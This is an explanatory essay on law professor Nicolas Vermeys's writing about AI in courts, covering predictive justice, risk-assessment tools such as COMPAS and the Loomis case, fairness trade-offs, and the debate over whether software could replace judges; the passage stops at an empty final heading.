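# Nicolas Vermeys on artificial intelligence in the courts: prediction, judging and access to justice

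## Who is Nicolas Vermeys, and which uses of AI in court are at issue?

Nicolas Vermeys is a professor of law at the Université de Montréal who works on information security and the use of technology in courts. He writes about the legal risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in courts and helps run a laboratory that builds software for them. AI can assign cases, predict how much work each will take, summarise evidence, draft judgments and score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. More ambitious systems would settle small disputes without a judge. Supporters hope AI will reduce the high costs and long delays that keep many people out of court. Critics worry about bias, secrecy and the loss of a human being who listens and gives reasons.

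### Posts and partners

*Cyberjustice et intelligence artificielle* (Benyekhlef, 2026), the programme of a June 2026 summer school, lists Vermeys as professor in the Faculty of Law, director of the Centre de recherche en droit public (the university's public-law research centre) and deputy director of the Cyberjustice Laboratory. According to *Nicolas Vermeys*, a short biography on odr.info, he belongs to the Quebec Bar and is a certified information-systems security professional, which is unusual for a law professor. His 2010 book, *Responsabilité civile et sécurité informationnelle*, is about civil liability and information security. His security training shows in his work on AI, where he and his co-authors tend to ask what data goes into a system and who could tamper with it.

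Karim Benyekhlef, a law professor at the same university, has directed the Cyberjustice Laboratory since it opened in 2010. The Laboratory grew out of projects he ran from the mid-1990s on online dispute resolution (ODR), the settling of disputes through an internet platform. It later extended its work to courts and administrative tribunals. According to Benyekhlef, nearly fifty researchers and about forty partners now take part. The partners include courts, bar associations and ministries, so the Laboratory works with some of the kinds of institution it studies. It also makes tools for the public, including the PARLe platform for settling disputes and JusticeBot, which guides people towards possible legal remedies.

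ACT (Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies) is the Laboratory's large research project on AI and justice. Vermeys led one of its sub-projects, according to the ACT Project's *Nicolas Vermeys* page. The project's *Annexe bibliographique* counts 610 products, including 201 presentations. Most of the 610 are other people's work, so a Laboratory paper should not be read as a statement of Vermeys's views unless he signed it.

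The other relevant partner is the Center for Legal and Court Technology at William & Mary Law School in Williamsburg, Virginia. Its director, Fredric Lederer, is on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's list of researchers, and Vermeys was a visiting associate professor at William & Mary in 2018.

### The writings and talks

The earliest relevant texts cover court technology in general. Vermeys and Benyekhlef wrote a 2010 book chapter on a method for reforming judicial processes through technology, and another in 2012 called "ODR and the Courts". Both are free online and were still required reading at the 2026 summer school.

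Vermeys's publications on AI begin in 2018 with *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI* (Giuffrida, Lederer and Vermeys, 2018), a law review article that anyone can download. It surveyed the legal problems that AI and connected devices were likely to cause. Iria Giuffrida was then the Williamsburg centre's associate director for research. The authors disclose that their money came from a foundation grant funded by the network equipment company Cisco, though the article discusses risks far more than benefits. In the same year Vermeys published a French article of his own on civil liability for autonomous agents, which the ACT Project lists among its publications.

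On 19 May 2019, Lederer, Giuffrida and Vermeys gave an introduction to AI and its "ecosystem" in Williamsburg, at an event called "2029: A Courthouse Odyssey". The ACT Project separately lists a talk by Lederer that month, under nearly the same title, at the Williamsburg centre's conference for affiliated courts. This was probably the same meeting, so the audience probably came from the courts. On 25 September, Vermeys and Gregory Lewkowicz spoke in Brussels on how legal rules migrate into technical devices, at a meeting of Quebec and Belgian research funders. Only the titles of these talks are available.

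The text closest to the subject is "The Computer As the Court: How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Judicial Processes?", a chapter in *New Pathways to Civil Justice in Europe*, a Springer volume edited by Kramer, Biard and colleagues. Erasmus University Rotterdam's catalogue dates the book to 17 September 2021, but it grew out of a November 2018 conference in Rotterdam. The chapter is not open access, but the editors' introduction is. According to its short summary of the chapter, current AI cannot replace judges but can support them.

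His later items are less directly related to the topic. Vermeys (2023), in *Espaces de justice*, introduced a journal issue from a lecture series on the spaces in which justice takes place. In February 2026 the Spanish press covered Vermeys, Benyekhlef and their colleague Valentin Callipel on digital sovereignty and technology regulation, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *In the News Nicolas Vermeys*. His session at the June 2026 summer school was a simulated trial in mixed reality, using virtual reality and the Laboratory's courtroom software.

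Much of the present debate about AI in courts concerns large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write and summarise in ordinary language. The 2018 article and the conference behind the 2021 chapter both date from about four years before chatbots built on these models reached the general public.

### What the 2018 article means by AI

Giuffrida and colleagues begin by noting that nobody agrees on what AI is. They dismiss a dictionary definition, a machine's imitation of intelligent human behaviour, as "at best misleading and functionally useless". They describe AI as a combination of advanced algorithms, large pools of data and the technologies that exploit them. An algorithm is the set of software rules that a computer follows. Machine learning is a computer's ability to modify its own programming in response to new data. Their example is a computer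 on a factory line that finds that employees work more efficiently when afternoons are cooler and lowers the temperature from 69 to 67 degrees.

They also warn against the vocabulary used to describe computers. In a Canadian case between Apple and a company called Mackintosh Computers, Justice Mahoney objected that words such as "memory" and "understand" properly describe thinking beings and are metaphors when applied to computers. The authors think his warning still holds.

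Their definition is broad enough to include spam filters, film recommendations and hypothetical sentient robots. A court rule that regulated "AI" in this sense would also apply to the spam filter on the registry's email. The definition is also too broad to explain how a system produces a particular result. Following one dispute through three kinds of system helps to show this.

### One cold apartment, three systems

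Suppose a tenant in Montreal goes 21 days in January without heating and wants part of the rent back. The tenant complained in writing. The landlord replies that the plumber came as soon as possible and that the tenant was a month behind on the rent. (The rules and figures below are imaginary.)

A lawyer and a programmer build a rule-based system by writing the law as a set of conditions. One rule might be that the landlord owes half the rent for each cold day if the lease includes heating, the heating failed for more than two days, and the tenant told the landlord. The tenant answers questions about these conditions, and the program applies the rule. The same answers always give the same result, and anyone can trace the rule that produced it. Words like "reasonable" are harder to program. If the law requires the landlord to act within a reasonable time, the programmer must either leave that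 question to a person or choose a number of days, which is making law in a small way.

A machine-learning predictor starts from past decisions, perhaps several thousand of them. Programmers turn each case into numbers, such as the days without heat, and record who won. A training procedure then adjusts a weight for each factor until the predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. In a simple version, the program computes

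z = −2.0 + 0.1 × (days without heat) + 0.8 × (written complaint) − 0.7 × (rent arrears)

where the last two factors count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For this tenant z is 0.2, and the chance of winning comes out at about 55%. Without the arrears z would be 0.9 and the chance about 71%. Yet nobody wrote a rule that late rent weakens a claim for heating. Tenants in arrears simply lost more often in the past. There may have been a good legal reason for that, or they may have had no lawyer, and the weight would look the same either way.

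Predictive justice is the use of statistics or machine learning on past cases to estimate how a new one will end. Some of Vermeys's colleagues have worked on predicting landlord and tenant decisions. The ACT Project lists a 2019 conference paper on the subject by Hannes Westermann, Vern Walker, Kevin Ashley and Benyekhlef.

A large language model works on the text itself. Someone types in the two accounts and asks for a draft decision. The software splits this text into short pieces, called tokens, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of weights, which developers set by training the model first to predict the next token in existing text and then to produce answers that human or automated graders score highly. The draft may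 state the law correctly, especially if the developers supply the statute and the relevant decisions along with the question. But the model generates citations by the same calculation as the rest of the text, so it can cite, in correct legal form, a judgment that no court ever gave.

The difference matters most to the losing party. Due process, which Canadian lawyers often call procedural fairness, includes the right to know the opposing case, answer it and receive reasons. A landlord who loses under the rule-based program can challenge the two-day rule, but one who loses under the predictor would have to challenge the choice of past cases or the weights. The language model provides written reasons, which may be good, but they are also generated text and do not reliably show how the software reached the result.

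### The problems that Giuffrida, Lederer and Vermeys foresaw

The three authors worried more about data than about code. Google's question-answering algorithm once wrongly identified Barack Obama as a Muslim because it had drawn on websites that spread the falsehood. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist messages within a day, after internet users bombarded it with offensive ones. The authors said the program was not at fault in either case. They added that a person who trains a system can introduce bias even when the data is accurate, and they mentioned software that predicts crime and tools that inform sentencing as possible examples.

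The article's most useful point for courts may be in a footnote, where Giuffrida and colleagues give three possible explanations for a tool wrongly predicting that members of racial minorities are more likely to reoffend: a defect in the algorithm, a defect in the data, or an accurate reflection of a racially biased justice system. Engineers may be able to fix the first two, but the third is much harder because a system that learns from court records will reproduce whatever the courts have been doing.

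Another problem is opacity, which sometimes arises because a company keeps its algorithm secret to protect its business. A legislature can deal with that by ordering disclosure. In other cases the programmers themselves cannot explain a result, because the system has changed in response to data they never saw, and disclosure does little good. The authors conclude that a real explanation would have to cover the whole "technological ecosystem" around a device, including every source that feeds it. That is more than we ask of judges, who give the parties reasons that a higher court can test, not a complete account of what caused the decision. The article doesn't explain why software should meet a different standard.

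The influence of information security is clearest in the passage on sabotage. A hacker could erase a system's data or tamper with its code, but Giuffrida and colleagues think it more insidious to feed the system false data and "let it learn itself into chaos". In courts, misleading data is probably more common without any hacking. If landlords settle the claims they expect to lose, the published decisions will mostly involve tenants with weaker cases, and a predictor trained on them will underestimate the next tenant's chances.

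The article says little about evidence, which is odd in a tribute to Paul Giannelli, a leading scholar of scientific evidence. Its introduction asks when, if ever, a computer's "statement" might be hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, and it is hard to say whether that concern applies to a machine's output. The article never returns to the question, and gives far more space to smart contracts and to who should pay when a machine causes harm.

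Their advice to lawmakers is cautious. They point out that existing law, with some adjustment, came to cover most internet problems, and they expect much the same for AI. Laws that guess at the future become outdated: the District of Columbia required a driver in the control seat of every autonomous car, and a few years later General Motors announced cars with no steering wheel. To decide whether a new law is necessary, they adapt five questions from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Lawmakers should ask which rights they want to protect, what risks AI poses to those rights, how well current law reduces the risks, what new risks would come from applying current law to AI, and what burdens that law imposes. The checklist is sensible, but they do not apply it to courts.

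### Four uses of AI in court

Giuffrida and colleagues also do not sort the ways a court might use AI. *Judge v robot?*, an article on the website of the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, sorts technology by whether it replaces, supports or supplements the judge. Dividing the uses into four is more useful here because it separates them by what is at stake for the people involved.

Administration is the least dramatic use. Kramer and colleagues mention software that manages court infrastructure, predicts how complex a case will be and allocates resources to match. This software does not rule on the tenant's claim, but it can still do harm, because a heating case placed at the back of the queue may not be heard until June, after the winter has passed.

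Decision support is software that gives a judge information, a draft or a recommendation but leaves the decision to the judge. It can summarise long documents, search for legislation and past cases, or draft the judgment. Kramer and colleagues say the judge then has a duty to review and approve that draft. The 55% prediction would also count as decision support if the judge saw it. If only the tenant saw it, while deciding whether to sue, it would be legal information and would not involve the court.

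Risk scoring deserves separate treatment, though it could be considered a form of decision support. A risk-assessment tool estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, and judges use the score in bail, sentencing or parole decisions. The best-known example is COMPAS, an American product. Giuffrida and colleagues imagine a judge who consults such a report before passing sentence. Witnesses can confirm or deny what happened in January in the tenant's case, but they cannot testify to what a defendant will do in the future. A defendant may also lose their liberty because of a high score.

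The last use is the automated decision, which software produces without a human deciding the individual case. This does not require advanced AI. If the law made its output binding, the rule-based program above could order the landlord to pay as soon as the tenant had answered its questions. The line between automated decisions and decision support is less clear than the definitions suggest, because it depends on how the judge behaves. A judge who checks a draft against the file has made the decision, but it is hard to say that a judge who signs forty drafts in an afternoon has decided those cases.

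## What may a court do with a risk score or a predicted outcome?

Vermeys has said little about risk-assessment tools, and nearly all of it is in the 2018 article by Giuffrida and colleagues. The article doesn't name COMPAS or mention the Wisconsin judgment that had ruled on it two years earlier, though a footnote cites the news investigation that made the tool notorious. It also doesn't explain how a defendant could contest a score. The 2021 chapter sounds more hopeful about predicting judges' behaviour. As Kramer and colleagues summarise it, AI could help prevent conscious and unconscious bias in judges, and could predict how disposed a judge is to rely on certain arguments.

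### How a risk score is made

Someone first has to decide what the score will predict. For bail, it might be a missed court date, and for sentencing, a new arrest or conviction within a few years. The developer then sets weights for facts such as age, charges and earlier convictions. The method is similar to the heating predictor's, but the weights are based on the records of people whom courts released in the past.

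The tools that produce risk scores are often simpler than the word AI suggests. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most of those in use rely on old statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American bail tool, uses nine factors, and its developers seem to have rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

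In an invented example, a bail tool gives two points for being under 23, one for a pending charge and two for an earlier missed court date. A 20-year-old with all three has five points. Of the past defendants with five points, 35% missed their next hearing, and the developer calls anything above 30% "high risk". The judge may see only that label, even though 65% of those defendants came to court. A lower cut-off would identify more of the defendants who would miss court, but it would also label more who would attend as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative, so it seems odd to leave it to the developer.

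The tools do better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reviews that found 0.64 to 0.73 for bail tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. At 0.70, a tool ranks three in ten pairs the wrong way round. The AUC doesn't show whether 35% of people with a stated risk of 35% reoffend. A judge would probably want to know that most, but very few studies report it.

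### The Loomis case

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS charts that put him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge referred to the charts when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

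Loomis argued that the court's use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated due process. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group of similar people instead of him, and that the tool took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that counting sex made the tool more accurate. There is some support for the second point: Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools overestimate women's risk if they treat women like men. But the court also set limits. A judge may consider the score when asking whether an offender can live safely under supervision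 in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals;
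- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- the developers designed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply, because a judge who decides that someone is too dangerous to supervise in the community has more or less decided on prison. A warning that the weights are secret doesn't help a defendant find a mistake in them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

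The secrecy around COMPAS should have been fixable by the 2018 article's reasoning, because its programmers can probably explain how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. The article's other concern, that nobody can properly inspect data drawn from all over the internet, doesn't fit COMPAS well either, because its inputs are mostly a questionnaire and a criminal record. Loomis lacked the weights and the sample behind them, and a court could have ordered the company to produce both.

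In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged several risk tools that the federal prison service used on him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had not checked that the tools worked for Indigenous people. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. However, he lost his constitutional claims, and the duty binds the prison service, not a sentencing judge. In *Rapport du Canada sur l'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice*, Vermeys's colleagues Benyekhlef and Lefebvre (2022) treat the right to equality as inseparable from a guarantee of transparency.

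### Why both sides could be right about race

Seven weeks before the Loomis ruling, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", which the 2018 article cites in a footnote. They had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for both races. In each group, about six in ten people with higher scores reoffended.

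These findings are consistent with each other. In a hypothetical example that is not from Vermeys, a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

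A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a bad score. The reason is arithmetic. If *b* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

Since *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *b* can make a difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, except in very unusual cases, no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates.

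A court could require that the tool wrongly flag only 10% of the people in each group who don't reoffend, which would be five people in the first group. If 60% of its flags still had to be right, it could rightly flag only seven or eight people in that group and would miss more than forty of the fifty reoffenders. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would also make the rates equal, but it would wrongly flag 24 more people and help nobody.

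All this assumes that we know who reoffended, but researchers usually count arrests or convictions. If police watch the first group more closely, part of the gap between 50 and 20 reflects policing, and a tool could pass the company's test while repeating the bias. Giuffrida and colleagues raise this problem of a racially biased justice system in their footnote. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that count missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

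### What judges do with the scores

The Loomis limits make most sense if judges are likely to rely too heavily on scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of this. Their review is not exhaustive and the studies are overwhelmingly American, but it covers the first randomised field trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a sample of 1,891. Judges received the PSA's assessment in a random selection of bail cases and decided the others without it. When they had it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases, and this held across sex and race. The 70% figure does not by itself show deference, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions without the assessment.

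Laboratory studies also found modest effects. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another, people who saw the score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that using the tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so these figures deserve less weight than the trial's results.

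Judges' departures from a risk score may matter more than their obedience to it. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode it, and that black offenders tended to get longer sentences when they did. The tool's influence also shrank over time, which suggests that judges were not growing dependent on it. But Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely than their weaker colleagues to release people charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address predicts little. *Loomis* tells judges to treat the score as one factor among several, so whether their decisions improve on it depends on the judge.

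The strongest evidence for the tools comes from a simulation. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail cases in which judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The court assigned cases at random to stricter and more lenient judges, which helped the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. If a machine-learning model had chosen whom to release, crime (here mostly missed court dates) could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The Wisconsin trial produced no comparable improvement, although it tested a much simpler tool and left the decision to the judge.

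### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

Predictive justice forecasts what the judge will do, not what the defendant will do. French-speaking writers are wary of the name. The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in courts calls it "justice dite prédictive" (so-called predictive justice). In *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, Hyde, Delaborde and Bernard (2025) prefer "justice prévisionnelle", which is closer in meaning to "forecasting".

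In the best-known experiment, published in October 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues took 584 cases of the European Court of Human Rights about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life. Half had ended in a finding of violation. They removed the verdicts and turned the remaining text into counts of words and short phrases, along with clusters of related terms. They trained a program on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every case. The best version matched the court's decision 79% of the time, while random guessing would have matched it about 50% of the time. Barraud (2017), in *Un algorithme capable de prédire les décisions des juges*, asked in his subtitle whether justice was heading towards robotisation.

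This evidence doesn't take us that far. The researchers did not have the applications sent to Strasbourg, so they used the published judgments, which they acknowledged were a crude substitute. But the court finalises its account of the facts once it knows the outcome. A drafter explaining why a prison cell was inhuman will naturally describe its size and the missing medical care in detail. The program may therefore have learned how the court writes up a violation, and a judge who wants help before deciding has no such text to give it. A current language model would handle the text far better, but it would have the same problem, and its training data may include the judgment.

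Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling later ran a more realistic test by training on older cases to predict newer ones. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. In a separate test, they reached 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames, which are not a legal basis for a decision.

### Should the judge see the prediction?

Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, two Dutch researchers in AI and law, object in *On the Relevance of Algorithmic Decision Predictors for Judicial Decision Making* (2021) that predicting a decision is different from justifying it. A predictor estimates what judges tend to do, while a judge has to work out what the law requires and give reasons. In the Montreal heating case, rent arrears cut the tenant's chances from 71% to 55%, but a judge who ruled against the tenant because of the arrears would still need a rule that made them relevant. Better accuracy wouldn't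 solve this, because a judge using a program that is right 79% of the time can't tell from its prediction whether the case at hand is among the 21% it gets wrong.

A prediction of how a court will rule can also be checked only against what judges decide, so it counts as correct whenever it agrees with them, even when they are wrong. A bail forecast can show that a judge was wrong, because it can be checked against whether the defendant comes to court.

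Still, there is a good case for letting judges see predictions, because judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though cases were assigned to them at random. A prediction built from colleagues' decisions could warn a judge that a provisional ruling is unusual. The judge would then either find a reason for the difference or think again, so the prediction could be useful without serving as a justification for the ruling. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate bail judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it left out some of their inconsistency. Vermeys may have this in mind when he suggests that AI could prevent bias in judges. He also suggests predicting which arguments a judge favours, but this seems more useful to lawyers, and since 2019 it has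 been a crime in France to reuse judges' identities to predict their decisions.

If courts show judges a predicted outcome, the judge should write down a provisional view before seeing it. Experiments have repeatedly shown that judges' decisions shift towards a number they have already seen, even an irrelevant one. The parties should see the prediction too, so that they can respond to it. A tenant who knows that the judge has read "55%" can argue that the arrears shouldn't count, or that most tenants in the past cases had no lawyer.

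## Can a computer take the place of a judge?

In his 2021 chapter "The Computer As the Court", Vermeys asks whether software could decide cases itself, rather than only give a judge predictions, and he concludes that it can't yet. According to the ACT Project, he had given a talk with the same title in Las Vegas in July 2019.

### The argument of "The Computer As the Court"

Vermeys begins with the hype about legal technology and the constant news stories about robots replacing people, even in courts. As Kramer and colleagues summarise it, the rest of the argument is short:

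1. Current AI is not developed enough to replace a judge. This is a claim about the technology of the time.
2. Courts should not hand decisions to a system that can't do the job. This is a principle, which the editors leave unstated, presumably because hardly anyone would dispute it.
3. AI can do some things that help a judge decide, such as guarding against bias. This is another claim about technology.
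4. Courts can therefore use AI to support judges but not to replace them.

The conclusion holds only as long as AI is too weak to do a judge's job. If a later system could do that job, the argument would give no reason to keep it out of court.

That weakness is now harder to demonstrate. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) accepts that AI can present the facts, summarise the evidence and state the law as a judge would, but argues that judging involves more than that. In 2018 no program could have written a convincing judgment in the Montreal heating case, whereas today anyone can get one in about a minute. The judgment may still be wrong, but this is hard to check because, as with predicted outcomes, there is no independent record of the right answer. Researchers can only test whether the software agrees with judges, or whether experienced lawyers prefer its ruling when they don't know who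 wrote it.

In another chapter of the same book, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini make an argument that doesn't depend on how good the software is. Kramer and colleagues report that the two find replacing judges promising if we look only at consequences, but questionable if we ask what courts owe people regardless of consequences. Amoroso and Tamburrini would divide a court's work into layers and decide what a human controller must do in each. This is more precise than "support, don't replace", because supporting a judge can mean anything from sorting the mail to writing the reasons for a judgment.

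Vermeys also spoke on the subject to court staff and judges in 2019. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Le Lab à la Court Technology Conference de Nouvelle-Orléans* (2019) announced two talks that September, one on separating hype from reality and one on how AI "ecosystems" would affect law, lawyers and courts. Dory Reiling, a retired Dutch judge, moderated the first. Reiling (2019), in *CTC2019 Day Three*, lists the topics of that talk: how AI works, how a tribunal in Vancouver used it, its known drawbacks, and whether the Council of Europe's ethical principles could counter them. In November Vermeys spoke at a judges' conference in Montreal about AI's effects on the judicial function, but only the title of that talk is available.

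### A presumption against machine judges

Vermeys returned to the question in October 2023, after chatbots had reached the public. He wrote "JudicialTech Supporting Justice" with the English barrister Jeremy Barnett, the computer scientist Philip Treleaven, the Australian law professor John Zeleznikow and Lederer. They summarised it in the Law Gazette, an English legal magazine. They mainly recommend a presumption against decision-making algorithms in ordinary civil and criminal cases, unless the technology has passed robust testing supervised by judges.

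The presumption is meant to protect public confidence and the rule of law. In practice it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the software. That seems right, since a losing party can't choose another court.

The authors want judges to supervise the testing because computer scientists would otherwise impose their own definitions of bias. This is a real danger, since the COMPAS dispute was about which definition of fairness to use. But judges would not be neutral, because they would be deciding whether a machine may do their job. Few of them could check a validation study without help from the same computer scientists.

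They also suggest that wrong or unfair decisions by an algorithm may require an automatic right of appeal to a human judge in every case. Suppose that software decides 1,000 small claims and gets 100 of them wrong. If a third of the people who wrongly lost file an appeal, and the judge corrects every mistake in those cases, about 67 errors remain. The people who don't appeal are likely to be those with the least money, time or confidence. The court could send every case to a judge instead, but that would save very little work.

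Their other proposals are about testing systems safely. Developers would test new software in a "sandbox", a secure and monitored environment where it could fail without harming a real litigant. The authors think online dispute resolution is ideal for pilots, provided the parties consent. They also name an inaccurate dataset as one of the main risks. Testing could catch data that is wrong from the start, but not the false data that Giuffrida and colleagues feared someone might feed to a system already in use. The Law Gazette article doesn't mention written reasons or contracts with suppliers, which is surprising given the concerns about secrecy in the 2018 article.

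The paper describes one harm that none of these safeguards would prevent. If AI gives people good advice about their chances, fewer civil cases will come to trial. Courts in common-law countries develop the law by deciding disputes, so fewer trials would mean fewer precedents. A predictor would also have fewer recent decisions to learn from.

Their evidence that AI might judge well is weak. In a law tutorial group, ChatGPT proposed a sentence closer to the judge's than the students did. But doing better than law students doesn't show much skill at judging, and being closer to the judge's sentence is better only if that sentence was right.

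The authors defend the principle that humans should make legal decisions, yet they would let an algorithm decide once it had passed the tests. These positions conflict if the principle is absolute, but not if it is a default rule that applies while the technology is immature. The second reading fits Vermeys better, since he also wrote only about *current* AI in his chapter.

Barnett and Ormerod take a harder line in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers. They encourage "judicial support tools" but say that decision-making tools "are to be resisted at all costs", which leaves little room for a testing regime. David Ormerod, a criminal lawyer, did not co-write the 2023 paper.

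They think the distinction is very clear. Their example is a tool that would give a judge the likely range of sentences and outline points for the sentencing remarks. If it stipulated the sentence, it would be a decision tool. But a judge who reads "three to five years" before thinking about the case will probably not arrive at two. The range may well be correct, and consistency in sentencing is worth having, but the software would still have largely determined the sentence.

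### Does the law require a human?

If AI keeps improving, the case for human judges will have to rest on law or principle. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley asks whether Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, includes a right to a human judge. The article requires an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" but doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human. Its drafters finished in 1950 and had no reason to consider any other kind. Lefley therefore interprets Article 6 in light of human dignity, which she reads as including protection from dehumanisation.

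The dignity argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine, but its strength depends on the case. A parent who may lose custody of a child has a serious claim to be heard by a person, while a company chasing an unpaid invoice probably just wants the money.

A more technical objection in Canadian law is the rule against delegation. Someone to whom the law gives a power to decide must normally exercise it personally, so a judge could not normally let a program decide. But this rule limits judges, not legislatures, which can often change who decides. Legislatures have more freedom to do this with administrative tribunals than with the superior courts, because the Constitution provides for the appointment of superior court judges and the Supreme Court of Canada has held that legislatures cannot remove those courts' core powers. Quebec's housing tribunal, which would hear our tenant's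 claim about the heating, is an administrative tribunal, so automation might affect the tenant well before it affected a company with a large commercial dispute.

Another argument concerns accountability. Judges cannot be sued for their rulings and governments rarely manage to remove them, so they are less accountable than most professionals. They do, however, have to sit in public, sign their reasons and let a higher court examine those reasons. Software could also produce reasons for a higher court to examine, and bad software would be easier to withdraw than a bad judge would be to remove. But software can't take responsibility, so a legislature that authorised automated decisions would have to say which person or institution answers for a wrong one.

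### Estonia, China and England

Estonia's widely reported robot judge never existed. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the country's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design one for claims under €7,000, whose decisions could be appealed to a human. Journalists and law reviews repeated the story for years. In February 2022 the ministry said that it had no such project, nor any ambition for one, and that it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' workload.

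Estonian judges had described a more modest aim before the story appeared. In the 2018 Yearbook of Estonian Courts, Chief Justice Villu Kõve wrote that a judge with a hundred cases finds it very difficult to manage them all, and that AI might help by giving an overview. In the same yearbook, weighing values, social criteria and context remains the judge's job. The Estonian example therefore supports Vermeys's complaint about hype and is not evidence that a computer can judge even small claims.

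China has done much more, though claims about its "AI judges" also need checking. Kramer and colleagues say in a footnote that the Beijing Internet Court was the first to use chatbots to resolve cases. In 2019 the official news agency Xinhua described a more limited system, an animated judge with a synthetic voice that helped with repetitive work such as receiving litigants. Chinese courts have since gone much further with decision support. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate Court introduced a system based on a large language model that helps judges with filing, reading the case file, hearings and drafting.

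China's formal limit on AI in judging is as firm as any in the West. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court declared that AI must never decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that judges may choose not to use it. The same document lets courts use AI's results as a reference when supervising judges. Some Chinese courts have software that compares a judgment with earlier ones in similar cases and alerts the judge's superiors if it differs too much. Judges in these courts still sign every decision, but a judge who departs from the usual result could face questions from superiors who control the judge's career.

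Vermeys suggests that AI could prevent bias in judges. Software that detects an unusual ruling can give the judge a second opinion if nobody else sees the alert. The problem is that much the same software threatens judicial independence if the court president sees the alert too, because independence includes freedom from pressure by other judges. The summary of Vermeys's chapter doesn't say who would receive the alert.

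Geoffrey Vos, who became Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, suggested in October 2026 that AI could resolve many civil cases. This may be less radical than it sounds, because most county court judgments there are default judgments, which the court enters without a judge weighing the evidence because the defendant did not reply. Automating contested claims would be a much larger step, and under the 2023 paper's presumption the system would first have to pass a test supervised by judges. Vos and Vermeys could agree on that much, since neither permanently rules out automated decisions.

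### What the new rules allow

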